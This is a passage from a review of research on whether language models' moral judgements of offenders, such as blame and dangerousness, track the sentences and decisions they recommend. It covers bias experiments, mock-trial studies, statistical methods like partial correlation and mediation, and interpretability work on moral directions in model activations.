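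Deciding randomly was the most common choice for all three treatments. Models chose A in 16.0% of answers about kidneys, 11.9% about lung cancer and 23.3% about hips. The differences were not statistically significant across models, but two configurations gave sharply different answers depending on the treatment. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always decided randomly for kidneys and lung cancer, but gave A the hip replacement 85% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also without reasoning, chose A 33% of the time for kidneys and 73% for hips.

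Blame for the illness cannot explain this, because models rated B's responsibility for his osteoarthritis at only 1.75 out of 5. The more likely explanation is that smoking made B a worse candidate for surgery. A model may consider a patient's past when predicting how well treatment will work, even if it does not penalise him for that past.

An earlier kidney study by the same research group fits this explanation. Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University news article, that models chose confidently between patients who differed in age, dependants, health and drinking. They often based the choice on one factor, such as drinking, and almost never took the option of a coin flip. Hosseini and colleagues argue that differences such as age and general health gave the models an accepted reason to prefer one patient. Drinking could also have been such a reason if the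 models took it as a sign that a transplant might fail. The later vignettes ruled out this reason by stating that both patients had the same prospects.

If models treat offenders similarly, a model might lengthen a burglar's sentence because he is likely to break into another house, but not because he is contemptible. A single measure that combined blame and danger ratings would hide this difference.

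### From patients to offenders

The kidney experiments involved no punishment, and there is good reason to doubt that their results apply to it. People commonly think that punishment should depend on blame, but not that medical care should. *Ethics of Making Patients Responsible* argues against giving lower priority to patients who caused their own illness, because physicians would then have to blame their patients, which conflicts with the ethical foundations of the physician-patient relationship.

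A model could have learned this norm from medical texts. Its random choices might then be another case of rule reporting, in which it learned from some texts that smokers are responsible for smoking and from others that patients should be treated equally. This explanation is less certain because the norm is disputed. Shaw notes in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health* that Britain's National Health Service increasingly restricts treatment for patients with certain unhealthy habits. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that arise purely from luck but can accept those that result from responsible choices.

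A model that had learned sentencing norms in the same way would connect blame with punishment, because courts do. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that legal responsibility brings penalties, and leave open whether the gap would persist in a legal setting. The few relevant results suggest that it might not. When Tak and colleagues induced anger in a reasoning model, it tended to assign both more blame and more punishment in their legal cases. In the game run by Liu and colleagues, models punished more often than people did.

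Some philosophers argue that denying treatment because of past behaviour is a form of punishment that doctors should not impose. A model that applied this view could recommend treating the smoker and imprisoning a convicted burglar without contradiction.

The decisions also differ in structure. Patient B goes without a kidney only because A needs it, and hardly anyone would deny him one if there were enough for both. A prison sentence harms the burglar without giving what he loses to someone else. The burglar also harmed another person, whereas B's habit mainly harmed B himself.

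A judge also cannot normally decide a sentence by lot. The nearest equivalent to a random choice would be to give both burglars the same sentence, which could be ten years. Even if the gap carried over completely to sentencing, it would not make a model lenient, because the model would still punish the offence while disregarding its opinion of the offender.

Researchers could first describe two prisoners competing for one place on an early-release scheme. Both committed the same burglary and are equally unlikely to reoffend, but one did it out of spite and the other to pay a debt. The model would still be choosing between two people and could still draw lots, but the choice would involve punishment instead of medical care. If it rated the spiteful man as more blameworthy and still drew lots, medical ethics would be a poor explanation. The researchers could then remove the competition and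 the lottery by asking for a sentence for each man in separate conversations.

### Reporting someone close

Reporting a crime is closer to punishment than allocating a kidney is, because it exposes the offender to arrest. In an experiment published in April 2026, researchers asked six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, about witnessing an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The burglaries ranged from entering a shop through an open back door and taking small goods to cutting through a security gate. The offender could be anyone from a stranger to a member of the witness's family.

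The models answered three yes-or-no questions in separate prompts: whether reporting the offender would be right, whether people would do it, and whether the model itself would. On average, they called reporting right in more than 90% of cases and said they would report in more than 90%, but expected people to report in only about half. They expected less reporting when the offender was close to the witness, and their explanations of what people would do referred more often to loyalty. Their own decisions stayed much closer to their judgements of what was right.

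Here the models acted on their judgement even when doing so would expose a relative to punishment. The result also counts against the simplest form of rule reporting, in which a model repeats what people usually do. The models may still have been repeating what people usually say one *should* do.

The agreement between judgement and decision is less impressive than it looks, because two answers that are each "yes" in 90% of cases must match in at least 80% of them, even if neither affects the other. The judgement was also about the act of reporting, not about how blameworthy the offender was or what punishment he deserved. A witness can think it right to report a brother without thinking badly of him.

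The pattern was weaker in some open-weight models. The researchers also tested four versions of Ai2's OLMo, which differed in size and post-training. One judged reporting right in 84% of cases but chose to report in only 53%. Another judged it right in 77% and chose it in 61%. In a third, both figures were 99%. Whether a model acts on its judgement may depend partly on its size and how its developer trained it.

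## Whether the link remains when the offence is held constant

The most direct way to measure the link is to ask a model both how dangerous an offender is and what sentence to impose, then change the offender while keeping the offence the same. Few experiments have done this. In one of the closest, *The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations* (2026), researchers gave six AI systems (Copilot, Gemini, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Perplexity) a case of second-degree aggravated assault involving domestic violence. The case had two versions, identical except that the offender was a man in one and a woman in the other. The systems consistently rated the woman as less of a threat to the community and recommended a lighter sentence for her.

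This is evidence against the simplest form of rule reporting, in which a model gives the usual sentence for the offence regardless of who committed it. It doesn't show that the threat rating affected the sentence, since a model could have learned separately that women are less often violent and that they get shorter sentences.

Two offenders are also too few to measure how closely ratings and sentences follow each other. Suppose a model recommends 10 years for the man, whom it rates 8 for threat, and 7 years for the woman, whom it rates 6. Two points always lie on a straight line, so *r* is 1 whatever produced the numbers. A better test would use descriptions of many men and women who committed the same assault. If a man rated 6 for threat also got about 7 years, the sentence would seem to follow the rating. If he still got 10, the model would seem to be responding to his sex.

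Other experiments changed the person and recorded only the decision, as Hofmann and colleagues did when they varied a defendant's dialect. In theft cases set under Polish law, versions of Llama and Mixtral recommended different sentences depending on the thief's sex and number of children, neither of which should legally matter. Another experiment tested five models from 2025 for a halo effect, in which one good or bad quality affects the judgement of everything else. It used details unrelated to the crime, such as the prestige of a person's job, and found a weaker effect than in people. These experiments show that a model's decision can change with the person, but not whether its opinion of the person changes too.

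### Removing the effect of severity

When a study covers different offences, their severity can make judgements and penalties correlate even if neither affects the other. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), the experiment on reporting crimes, found a similar pattern. As the crime became more serious, models were more likely to say that reporting it was right and to choose to report it. Both answers became less common when the offender had a closer relationship with the witness.

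A *partial correlation* estimates how much of the correlation between two measures is left after removing their shared dependence on a third. With *D* for the danger rating, *P* for the penalty and *S* for severity, the formula is

*r*(*D*, *P* given *S*) = [*r*(*D*, *P*) − *r*(*D*, *S*) × *r*(*P*, *S*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*D*, *S*)²) × (1 − *r*(*P*, *S*)²)]

The product in the numerator is the correlation that danger and penalty would have if severity were all they had in common. The formula subtracts this from their actual correlation. The denominator adjusts for how much the two measures still vary once severity is accounted for.

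Here are two invented cases:

| | First invented case | Second invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Danger and penalty | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Danger and severity | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Penalty and severity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correlation expected from severity alone | 0.765 | 0.30 |
| Partial correlation | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Danger and penalty have the same strong link in both cases before severity is taken into account. In the first case, severity explains nearly all of the link. In the second, most of the link remains, because the partial correlation with severity held constant is (0.80 − 0.30) / √(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.50 / 0.69, or about 0.72.

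The first result is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the correlation between danger and penalty were 0.82 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would rise from 0.15 to 0.24, and if it were 0.78, the partial correlation would fall to 0.07. A study that covers offences from shoplifting to murder therefore needs a large number of cases for a reliable result.

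Imprecise measures of severity cause a different error: they can produce a partial correlation where no link exists. Suppose danger and penalty correlate at 0.765 only because both are related to severity, so the partial correlation should be zero. If a fifth of the variation in the severity scores is random noise, their correlations with danger and penalty fall to about 0.76 and 0.80, and the partial correlation comes out at 0.40.

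A model that judges a burglar harshly may also rate the burglary as more serious. Controlling for the model's own severity ratings would then remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Measuring severity by statutory maximum penalties, or by ratings from people who know nothing about the offender, would avoid this.

*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) is a real example of removing a third factor. Models playing people of different backgrounds answered a four-part stigma questionnaire on worries, isolation, self-judgement and community. The raw correlations between the parts were too high, largely because the answers in every part varied with the demographic details of the person being played. The researchers removed the part of each score that these details predicted and correlated what was left. In a small Llama model, worries and isolation then correlated at only 0.04, while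 isolation and self-judgement still correlated at 0.46. In a larger Llama model, self-judgement and community correlated at 0.86, which suggests that the model barely distinguished between them.

Which effects to remove depends on the question. If a model's low opinion of unemployed men raises both the danger ratings and the sentences it gives them, that is coupling, and removing the effect of employment would make the coupling disappear.

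In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), researchers had seven models rate the safety of neighbourhoods in Chicago, where the violent-crime rate and the percentage of Black residents correlate at 0.75. They could not tell which of the two the models were responding to. For six of the seven models, the estimated effect of demographics was indistinguishable from zero, but the researchers attributed this to the correlation in Chicago and did not take it as evidence that the models were unbiased. In a regression with only two predictors, a correlation of 0.75 makes the margin of error for each effect about one and a half times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

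Real court files would pose the same problem if the people who seem most dangerous have usually committed the worst offences. Researchers who write their own vignettes can avoid it by pairing every type of offender with every offence.

### The same act by a man or a woman

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, used this kind of matching on a large scale. They had language models write descriptions of misconduct that gave no gender for the wrongdoer or the victim, then had other models check the descriptions for hints of gender. They turned each description into two first-person requests for advice, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". In one scenario, someone who keeps bees with a partner has secretly spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether this was reasonable.

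The 1,298 scenarios covered intimate and public conflicts. The intimate conflicts were between partners and included financial control, invasion of privacy and mild violence. The public conflicts included false accusations and taking credit for a colleague's work. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replied to both versions of each scenario, and an evaluator model scored the replies. The table shows the average score for men minus the average score for women.

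| Measure of the reply | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Puts all the blame on the wrongdoer, from 0 to 100 | +23 | +6 |
| Percentage spent correcting or lecturing | +14 | +9 |
| Sympathetic or explanatory words | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Percentage showing empathy for the wrongdoer | −9 | −4 |

Blame and punitive language therefore shifted together even though the act was the same. In the public conflicts, the severity score hardly changed, so differences in how serious the models rated the act do not seem to explain why they were harsher towards men.

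If blame produced the punitive language, the models with the largest gender gap in blame should also have the largest gap in punitive words. For the intimate conflicts, the published averages give a correlation of only 0.13 between the two gaps across the ten models. But some models use three times as many punitive words as others, whoever they are addressing. Expressing each model's gap in punitive words as a percentage of the punitive words it used for men raises the correlation to 0.79. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the difference shows how much the result can depend on the units.

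The gap between men and women in punitive words did not rise and fall with the gap in blame across types of misconduct. Mild violence had the largest gap in punitive words (4.2) and the smallest in blame (19 points). Invasion of privacy had the smallest gap in punitive words (2.9) and the largest in blame (26 points). One possible reason is that models put nearly all the blame on anyone who is violent, man or woman, but still vary how harshly they express it.

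The scoring may also make blame and punitive language seem more closely linked than they are. One evaluator, Gemini 3 Pro, gave each reply all six scores, and a sentence such as "this is entirely your fault" could raise both the blame score and the count of punitive words. When Si and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the evaluator instead, 97.5% of the gaps kept the same direction. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the wrongdoer's gender also mostly agreed with the evaluator. These checks suggest the scores are reliable, but they do not show that blame and punitive language are independent measures.

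In the intimate scenarios, the man had a girlfriend and the woman had a boyfriend, so changing the wrongdoer's gender also changed the victim's. The models may have been reacting partly to harm done to a woman. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers gave four models accounts of personal conflicts and changed the gender of either the writer or the other party. Among the verdicts that changed, the change favoured women in 52% to 64% of cases when the writer's gender was changed, and in 69% to 84% when the other party's was. The models were thus more likely to blame a writer whose dispute was with a woman.

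Si and colleagues also found that the gender gaps tended to narrow as the misconduct became more serious, though they did not disappear. If this pattern extends to crime, a model's view of the offender might affect the sentences it recommends for shoplifting more than those for murder. The study can only suggest this, because the models advised someone who had behaved badly and did not recommend penalties.

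### Ratings and verdicts in a mock trial

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which people had acted as jurors in a sexual assault trial, this time using GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model read an eight-page transcript and had to give a formal decision. The 24 versions of the trial differed in the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the alleged assault and the accusation (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model responded 32 times to each version, for a total of 2,304 responses.

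The model first answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Some were about the defendant, such as how credible he was and how ashamed the model felt of his behaviour. The model then estimated the probability that he was guilty, from 0 to 100, and gave a verdict.

Several of the ratings correlated strongly with the probability of guilt. The number of accusers could explain part of these correlations, because a man with five accusers looks both more likely to be guilty and more like a habitual offender. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the number of accusers and the probability of guilt. Using that figure in the formula above gives the estimates in the last column.

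| Rating of the defendant | Correlation with probability of guilt | After removing the number of accusers |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit sexual assault in many situations | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Is a typical sex offender | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Model feels ashamed of his behaviour | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Is credible | −0.51 | −0.43 |

Most of each correlation remains, so the number of accusers does not fully explain the link between the models' view of the defendant and their decision. However, the decision was about guilt. A juror who thinks that a man would commit sexual assault in many situations presumably already thinks that he committed this assault, so the first rating and the probability of guilt are nearly the same judgement. In sentencing, the court has already decided guilt, so a model's danger rating for a convicted burglar and the sentence it recommends could be much less closely linked.

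The correlations also pool answers from three models. The average probability of guilt was about 67 for o1 and 62 for each of the other two. If o1 also rated the defendant's bad qualities higher, some of the correlation would reflect differences between models rather than how any one model judges. A tendency to give high numbers may also contribute. The probability of guilt correlated at 0.16 even with answers to a general question about whether reporting assault has become easier, which is unrelated to the defendant's character.

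### What mediation analysis can show

Sun and colleagues used mediation analysis to examine why the details of the trial affected the models' decisions. The method is easiest to follow with invented figures. Suppose a researcher has a model assess many burglars, half of them described as quiet and half as volatile, and finds the following:

- Calling a burglar volatile raises his danger rating by 4 points.
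- It also adds 1.5 years to his sentence.
- Among burglars with the same description, each extra point of danger goes with another 0.25 years.

The estimated effect through the danger rating is 4 × 0.25 = 1 year. The remaining half a year is the direct effect of the description. A mediation analysis would therefore attribute two-thirds of the total effect to perceived dangerousness.

In the mock trial, having more accusers raised the probability of guilt. Sun and colleagues found that the rating for whether the defendant would offend in many situations explained part of this effect, and the correlations above suggest that part was roughly 60%. The models also found each accuser more credible when there were several, which explained a further part. The defendant's race had a smaller effect, with White defendants more likely to be found guilty. The models were slightly more likely to see a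 White defendant as a typical sex offender, to feel ashamed of him and to doubt his word, and each rating explained some of the difference.

The shares for different ratings can overlap. The same calculation attributes about 53% of the accusers' effect to the "typical sex offender" rating, which, with the 60% for offending in many situations, adds up to more than 100%. The two ratings evidently measure much of the same thing, and one unfavourable impression of the defendant might explain both.

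Mediation analysis cannot establish that the rating caused the decision, because the researcher controls the description but not the rating. Suppose that in the burglary example the danger rating has no influence on the sentence, and calling the burglar volatile adds the full 1.5 years directly, perhaps because the model has learned that courts sentence such men more harshly. Suppose also that the model sometimes gives higher numbers for both the rating and the sentence, so that each extra point of danger comes with another 0.25 years. The analysis would produce the same figures as before and wrongly attribute one of the 1.5 years to dangerousness.

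As in the studies of people, the decision could also influence the ratings, even though the model writes its ratings first. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares how people and five models connect a physician's apparent motives with his character. It acknowledges that links between ratings given together do not show how anyone reached a judgement.

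A stronger design would vary the perceived danger directly. The case file could include a psychologist's report that gives the burglar's risk of reoffending as either 10% or 60%, chosen at random. If the higher figure raised both the danger rating and the sentence, the information about risk would have caused the longer sentence. A second experiment could vary something that makes the burglar contemptible but no more dangerous, such as whether he mocked his victim in court. That would help to separate a response to risk from a general dislike of him.

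### What defendants say in court

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested whether a defendant's statement changes the verdict. The experiment used 500 invented criminal cases in which the defendant had a plausible excuse, such as self-defence. Twenty models played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views. They decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, justified the act or expressed remorse. A practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements.

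The jurors chose either "not guilty" or an offence from a list. An expert had scored each offence's severity, up to a maximum of 15, and an acquittal counted as 0. If a juror chose an offence scored 8 before hearing the statement and one scored 5 afterwards, the statement had reduced severity by 3 points.

Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts did not change after the defendant made a statement. With Gemini 3 Flash, the statements lowered severity in 15% of decisions and raised it in 5%. With Qwen3, they lowered it in 11% and raised it in 19%. Fifteen of the 20 models became slightly harsher on average, although no model's average changed by more than 0.6 points.

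Greater remorse led to milder verdicts in a sizeable minority of the models, but had no clear effect in half of them. In Grok and a few GPT models it led to harsher verdicts, and the jurors often cited regret as an admission of guilt. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether remorse improves a model's opinion of an offender and thereby shortens his sentence. Remorse might help a convicted burglar more than it helped these defendants, because his guilt is already established.

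The statements could also change what a juror believed had happened. In one case, a juror who had found a woman guilty acquitted her after she explained that she had hidden a murder weapon to protect her family from retaliation. The evidence against her was the same, but her explanation gave the juror a reason to see the act differently. Readers may therefore see the offence differently even when the case file is unchanged.

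The jurors' political views made more difference than remorse or emotional force. Wu scored each juror from −5 (most conservative) to 5 (most liberal), scored each defendant's background by whether it would appeal more to conservatives or to liberals, and multiplied the two scores to measure fit. For example, a juror with a score of 4 and a defendant with a score of −3 have a fit of −12, a strong mismatch. In most models, a better fit made the statement more likely to reduce severity, and no model showed a significant opposite effect.

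Another comparison had no statements and changed only the defendant's background, so it is closer to the two burglars. In each case, one defendant fitted a stereotype likely to win sympathy from one political side, and another contradicted it. In nearly all the models, jurors from the sympathetic side gave the stereotypical defendant a milder verdict than the other defendant, and jurors from the opposing side gave a harsher one.

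The same defendant fared better with one juror and worse with another, which a fixed rule about certain types of defendant cannot explain. Role-play could explain this, so the results do not show whether models connect sympathy with leniency when they answer as themselves. The jurors also did not rate the defendants' character, so the experiment cannot show how closely character ratings would have matched the verdicts.

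### How the method can create or hide a link

The experiments by Liu and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues showed that asking several questions together can change the answers. Sun and colleagues asked for the nine ratings before the verdict. In their pilot study, GPT-4o and Claude judged the same trials without giving any ratings, and their average probability of guilt was about 63, compared with about 62 in the main study. The ratings therefore had little effect on the average, though giving them first could still have made individual decisions more consistent with them.

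Showing two defendants together can reverse a result. When o1 saw the dentist and the landscaper side by side, it judged the landscaper more likely to be guilty. When the models saw one defendant at a time, they gave the dentist a slightly higher probability of guilt, and the models did not differ significantly in this. A comparison makes it obvious what the researcher has changed, and the model may respond to that instead of to the case. In another experiment with simplified criminal cases, GPT-4o's judgements depended on whether it read the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first.

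A correlation can be meaningless when most answers bunch around one value. In the mock trial, Claude's estimates of guilt had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of only 2.7 points, compared with between 22 and 32 among people in the original experiment. Suppose a model gives nine out of ten burglars a danger rating of 4 and a sentence of 3 years. If it gives the tenth a rating of 7 and a sentence of 5 years, *r* is exactly 1, but only because of that one burglar. If it gives him 3 years like the others, *r* cannot be calculated, because the sentences do not vary. Reporting all the answers, or at least how many were identical, would reveal both problems.

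Random variation between runs, by contrast, makes a real link look weaker. If a fifth of the variation in both the danger ratings and the sentences is noise, a true correlation of 0.80 will appear as 0.64. Averaging ten runs for each burglar would raise the observed correlation to about 0.78, provided the noise is unrelated from run to run.

Yes-or-no decisions can also hide a link. The models in the mock trial gave a higher average probability of guilt than people did (about 64% compared with 59%) but convicted in only 21% of cases, compared with 49%, apparently because they required more certainty. If a model convicts only above 80%, a bad impression that raises its estimate from 50% to 65% will not change the verdict. A sentence in months is more sensitive, although small differences may still not show if a model tends to choose round numbers.

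Prison sentences are hard to analyse because researchers have to put different kinds of punishment on one scale. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested models on Chinese criminal cases, counted a life sentence as 400 months and an immediate death sentence as 600. It then took the logarithm of each sentence, which makes the step from one year to two as large as the step from ten to twenty. A few very long sentences could otherwise dominate a correlation, but the logarithm could also make a few extra months for a shoplifter count for as much as several extra years for a killer. A study of the link between moral judgements and recommended punishments could report results with and without the logarithm, since a link that appears in only one of them depends on the scale.

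*LLMs on Trial* also illustrates the risk of testing many characteristics at once. For the Chinese model GLM 4, the researchers tested 25 features of the cases and the people involved, and 9 had a statistically significant effect on sentence length. They used a lenient threshold that gives a feature with no effect a 10% chance of appearing significant, so two or three of the 25 would be expected to pass by chance even if none had an effect. Nine is well above that number, but it is impossible to tell from the count which of the nine effects are real, and a researcher who picked out the most striking one could easily choose a false result.

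## Whether both answers draw on the same thing inside the model

Suppose a model rates the volatile burglar 7 for danger and recommends five years in prison. One internal evaluation could have produced both numbers, or the model could have reached each separately, and the numbers would look the same either way. With open-weight models, researchers can investigate which happened by examining and changing the activations behind an answer. Most of this work concerns moral judgement in general, and very little concerns punishment.

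### Finding a judgement and removing it

To find a direction that tracks moral judgement, researchers run sentences about good acts and bad acts through a model. They average the hidden states for each group, subtract the bad-act average from the good-act average, and scale the difference to a length of 1 to get the direction, *v*. To calculate a new sentence's *projection*, *h* · *v*, they multiply each number in its hidden state, *h*, by the matching number in *v* and add the products. If the direction tracks moral judgement, sentences about kind acts should have higher projections than sentences about cruel ones.

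A model may contain such a direction without using it, so researchers also remove it and see which answers change. This is called *ablation*:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) × *v*

For example, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (2, 11), the projection of *h* onto *v* is 1.2 + 8.8 = 10. Subtracting 10 × *v*, which is (6, 8), from *h* leaves (−4, 3), which has a projection of 0. Subtracting 20 × *v* from *h* instead leaves (−10, −5), which has a projection of −10, so the model now represents a good act as an equally bad one.

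Researchers can also study a model's individual components, such as its *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. Even a small model has hundreds of them. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two versions of a sentence, copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes. They can also replace a head's output with its average over many sentences, which removes the head's information about the particular sentence.

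A researcher could test coupling directly by finding a direction in the model's activations that separates dangerous burglars from harmless ones, removing it, and asking for a danger rating and a recommended sentence in separate conversations. If both answers changed, they would draw on something in common inside the model. If only the danger rating changed, the model might be repeating a punishment it had learned, or it might be excluding its judgement of danger from the punishment.

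### A general sense of good and bad

*Value Entanglement* tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high prices. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, then made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People rated the 68 sentences for morality and for grammar, and their two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05). The correlation was 0.46 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the Qwen model gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages and −3.77 to an equally grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop.

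Price ratings showed the same problem. In another set of sentences, each act took place near an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of the object's value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's real price. Some small commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, also confused price with morality, but the large closed models did not.

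The researchers then reversed the moral direction in Qwen2.5-7B, because removing it had not worked reliably. As expected, the model's moral ratings became less accurate. But the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the layer where the change worked best. Moral information had apparently been interfering with the model's estimates of value.

Coupling might therefore come from a general sense of good and bad instead of a moral attitude towards the offender. If calling the burglar volatile makes the model judge everything in the case more negatively, his danger rating and his sentence could both rise without the model condemning him in particular. A researcher could check by asking the model what the stolen laptop was worth, which doesn't depend on the neighbours' opinion of the burglar. The model's estimate should fall if it is judging everything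 more negatively, and rise if it merely tends to give higher numbers.

However, the confusion went only one way. Neither bad grammar nor a cheap watch lowered the models' moral ratings. If one sense of good and bad had produced every rating, a few grammatical mistakes should have made the kidney donor seem less virtuous. The acts were also extreme. Two men who committed the same burglary differ much less morally, so any effect on other ratings may be smaller too.

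The sentences about bad acts might also have seemed ungrammatical because they were unusual. To test this, the researchers compared sentences that were equally predictable to the model, and the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40. They suspect the correlation comes from the training text, in which people use "good" for deeds, sentences and much else.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found evidence of something more specifically moral in base versions of Ai2's OLMo models. He trained a separate probe for each of six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and compared the probes' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine was 0.26 for the moral concerns and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions had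 something in common that the non-moral ones lacked.

Each probe had learned to tell moral text from neutral text, not good acts from bad ones, so the part they shared could indicate that a sentence is about morality rather than approval or disapproval. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that it could reflect emotional intensity.

### Morals, manners and luck

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether the supposedly moral parts of a model respond to moral content, to any judgement of conduct against a norm, or to the word "morally" in the prompt. They tested seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each.

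The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed by only a few words. One moral pair was about comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs involved etiquette (such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste or the use of evidence. A further group involved no judgement of a person, such as a pair about the harvest after different kinds of weather. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 pairs met the study's criteria.

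The researchers gave each model pairs of phrases to continue, each ending in "is morally" or just "is". For each phrase, they added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones. The difference between the two scores in a pair measured how strongly the model preferred the better phrase.

Using activation patching on earlier pairs, Liga and colleagues had identified ten attention heads in each model that seemed to be involved in moral judgement. On the new pairs, they calculated these heads' share of the total effect of all heads. The ratio of the share for moral pairs to the share for other norms was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing the ten heads' output in prompts with "morally" typically weakened the preference by 23% for moral pairs and 28% for other norms. The models therefore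 used the same heads to judge moral violations, such as mocking a child, and breaches of other norms, such as snubbing a host.

The heads also mattered for sentences the researchers had not written. On 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, an established set of moral test questions, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when ten random heads were removed.

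The same heads also responded to luck. The researchers wrote pairs in which something good or bad happened to a person through nobody's conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect for these pairs as for violations of non-moral norms. This could matter for the two burglars, because the volatile one also has no steady work, which may not be his fault. If a model handles misfortune and wrongdoing in the same way, his lack of work might count against him, though Liga and colleagues did not test whether one affects the other.

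Adding a single direction to the hidden state changed all these judgements. The researchers computed it only from pairs about non-moral norms, such as manners and prudence, but it made all 14 models judge moral phrases more favourably too. This is further evidence for a general sense of good and bad, from a wider range of judgements than *Value Entanglement* covered.

Even so, the models could distinguish the standards. In 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance, they gave the highest probability to the standard that the human annotators had chosen when a phrase ended in "is a matter of". This information had little influence on the verdict. When the researchers removed the direction for moral words from the eight smallest models, or swapped it for another standard's direction, the preference for the better moral phrase fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of them.

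A probe can also find information that a component barely uses. In 83% of cases, a classifier could tell from the ten heads' output which standard applied, but it did equally well with ten random heads. Finding a danger judgement in a model's activations while the model was choosing a prison sentence would not alone show that the judgement had lengthened the sentence.

Besides heads, Liga and colleagues examined *features*, which are recurring patterns that a separate network extracts from a model's hidden states. The features that had seemed moral were mostly responding to the word "morally". They were almost as active when a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally" as when a phrase was about a moral act, and they were nearly inactive without the word. A feature that seems to track condemnation of offenders could likewise be responding to "dangerous" or "punish" in the researcher's question.

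### Judging in words and choosing between options

Danger and blame ratings use evaluative language, whereas a prison sentence is a number and a decision between prison and a fine is a choice between options. Another experiment by Liga and colleagues suggests that this difference may matter. They labelled the two phrases in each pair "Option A" and "Option B" and had the models complete "I choose Option". Neither the question nor the answer contained an evaluative word.

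The models typically chose the better phrase in 90% of pairs. Removing the ten heads weakened this preference by a median of 24% for moral pairs and 21% for other norms, compared with 5% and 7% when random heads were removed. But removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for other norms. In two post-trained models, removing the ten heads made the preference stronger.

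In about half of the models, the heads that mattered for describing an act as good or bad did not clearly matter more than other heads for choosing between acts. A model might similarly use one set of heads to call a burglar dangerous but rely on them much less when choosing his punishment. The two answers could still agree because both depended on the same facts of the case.

This is only indirect evidence about punishment. The models chose between acts, not penalties, and the experiment did not test answers in years or money. The post-trained models also continued plain text instead of replying in their usual conversation format. A small change to the experiment, using "prison" and "a fine" as the two options, would show whether the same heads affect both a danger rating and a penalty.

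### What pre-training supplies and post-training changes

If one attitude links judgement and punishment, it could come from pretraining or post-training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short scenarios to find a direction for each concern, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

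All five directions were already present in every base model, but in the weakest cases a post about the relevant concern had a higher projection than a comparison post only slightly more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers also measured each direction at the layer where it worked best.

The effect of post-training on these directions varied by model. Post-training made the care direction more distinct in Llama 3.1-8B and the sanctity direction more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B and hardly changed them in Llama 3.1-70B. Yu and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates the moral distinctions and post-training selectively alters them. *Value Entanglement* found confusion of values in both base and post-trained models. In the experiment by Liga and colleagues, each head's share of the effect on moral answers was much the same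 before and after post-training, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Yu and colleagues also steered the models along each direction. This changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, usually in proportion to the strength of the steering, as well as their answers about personal values and political ideology. One internal change can therefore affect several kinds of answer, as value formation requires. But all these answers were about the model's own outlook, not decisions about other people.

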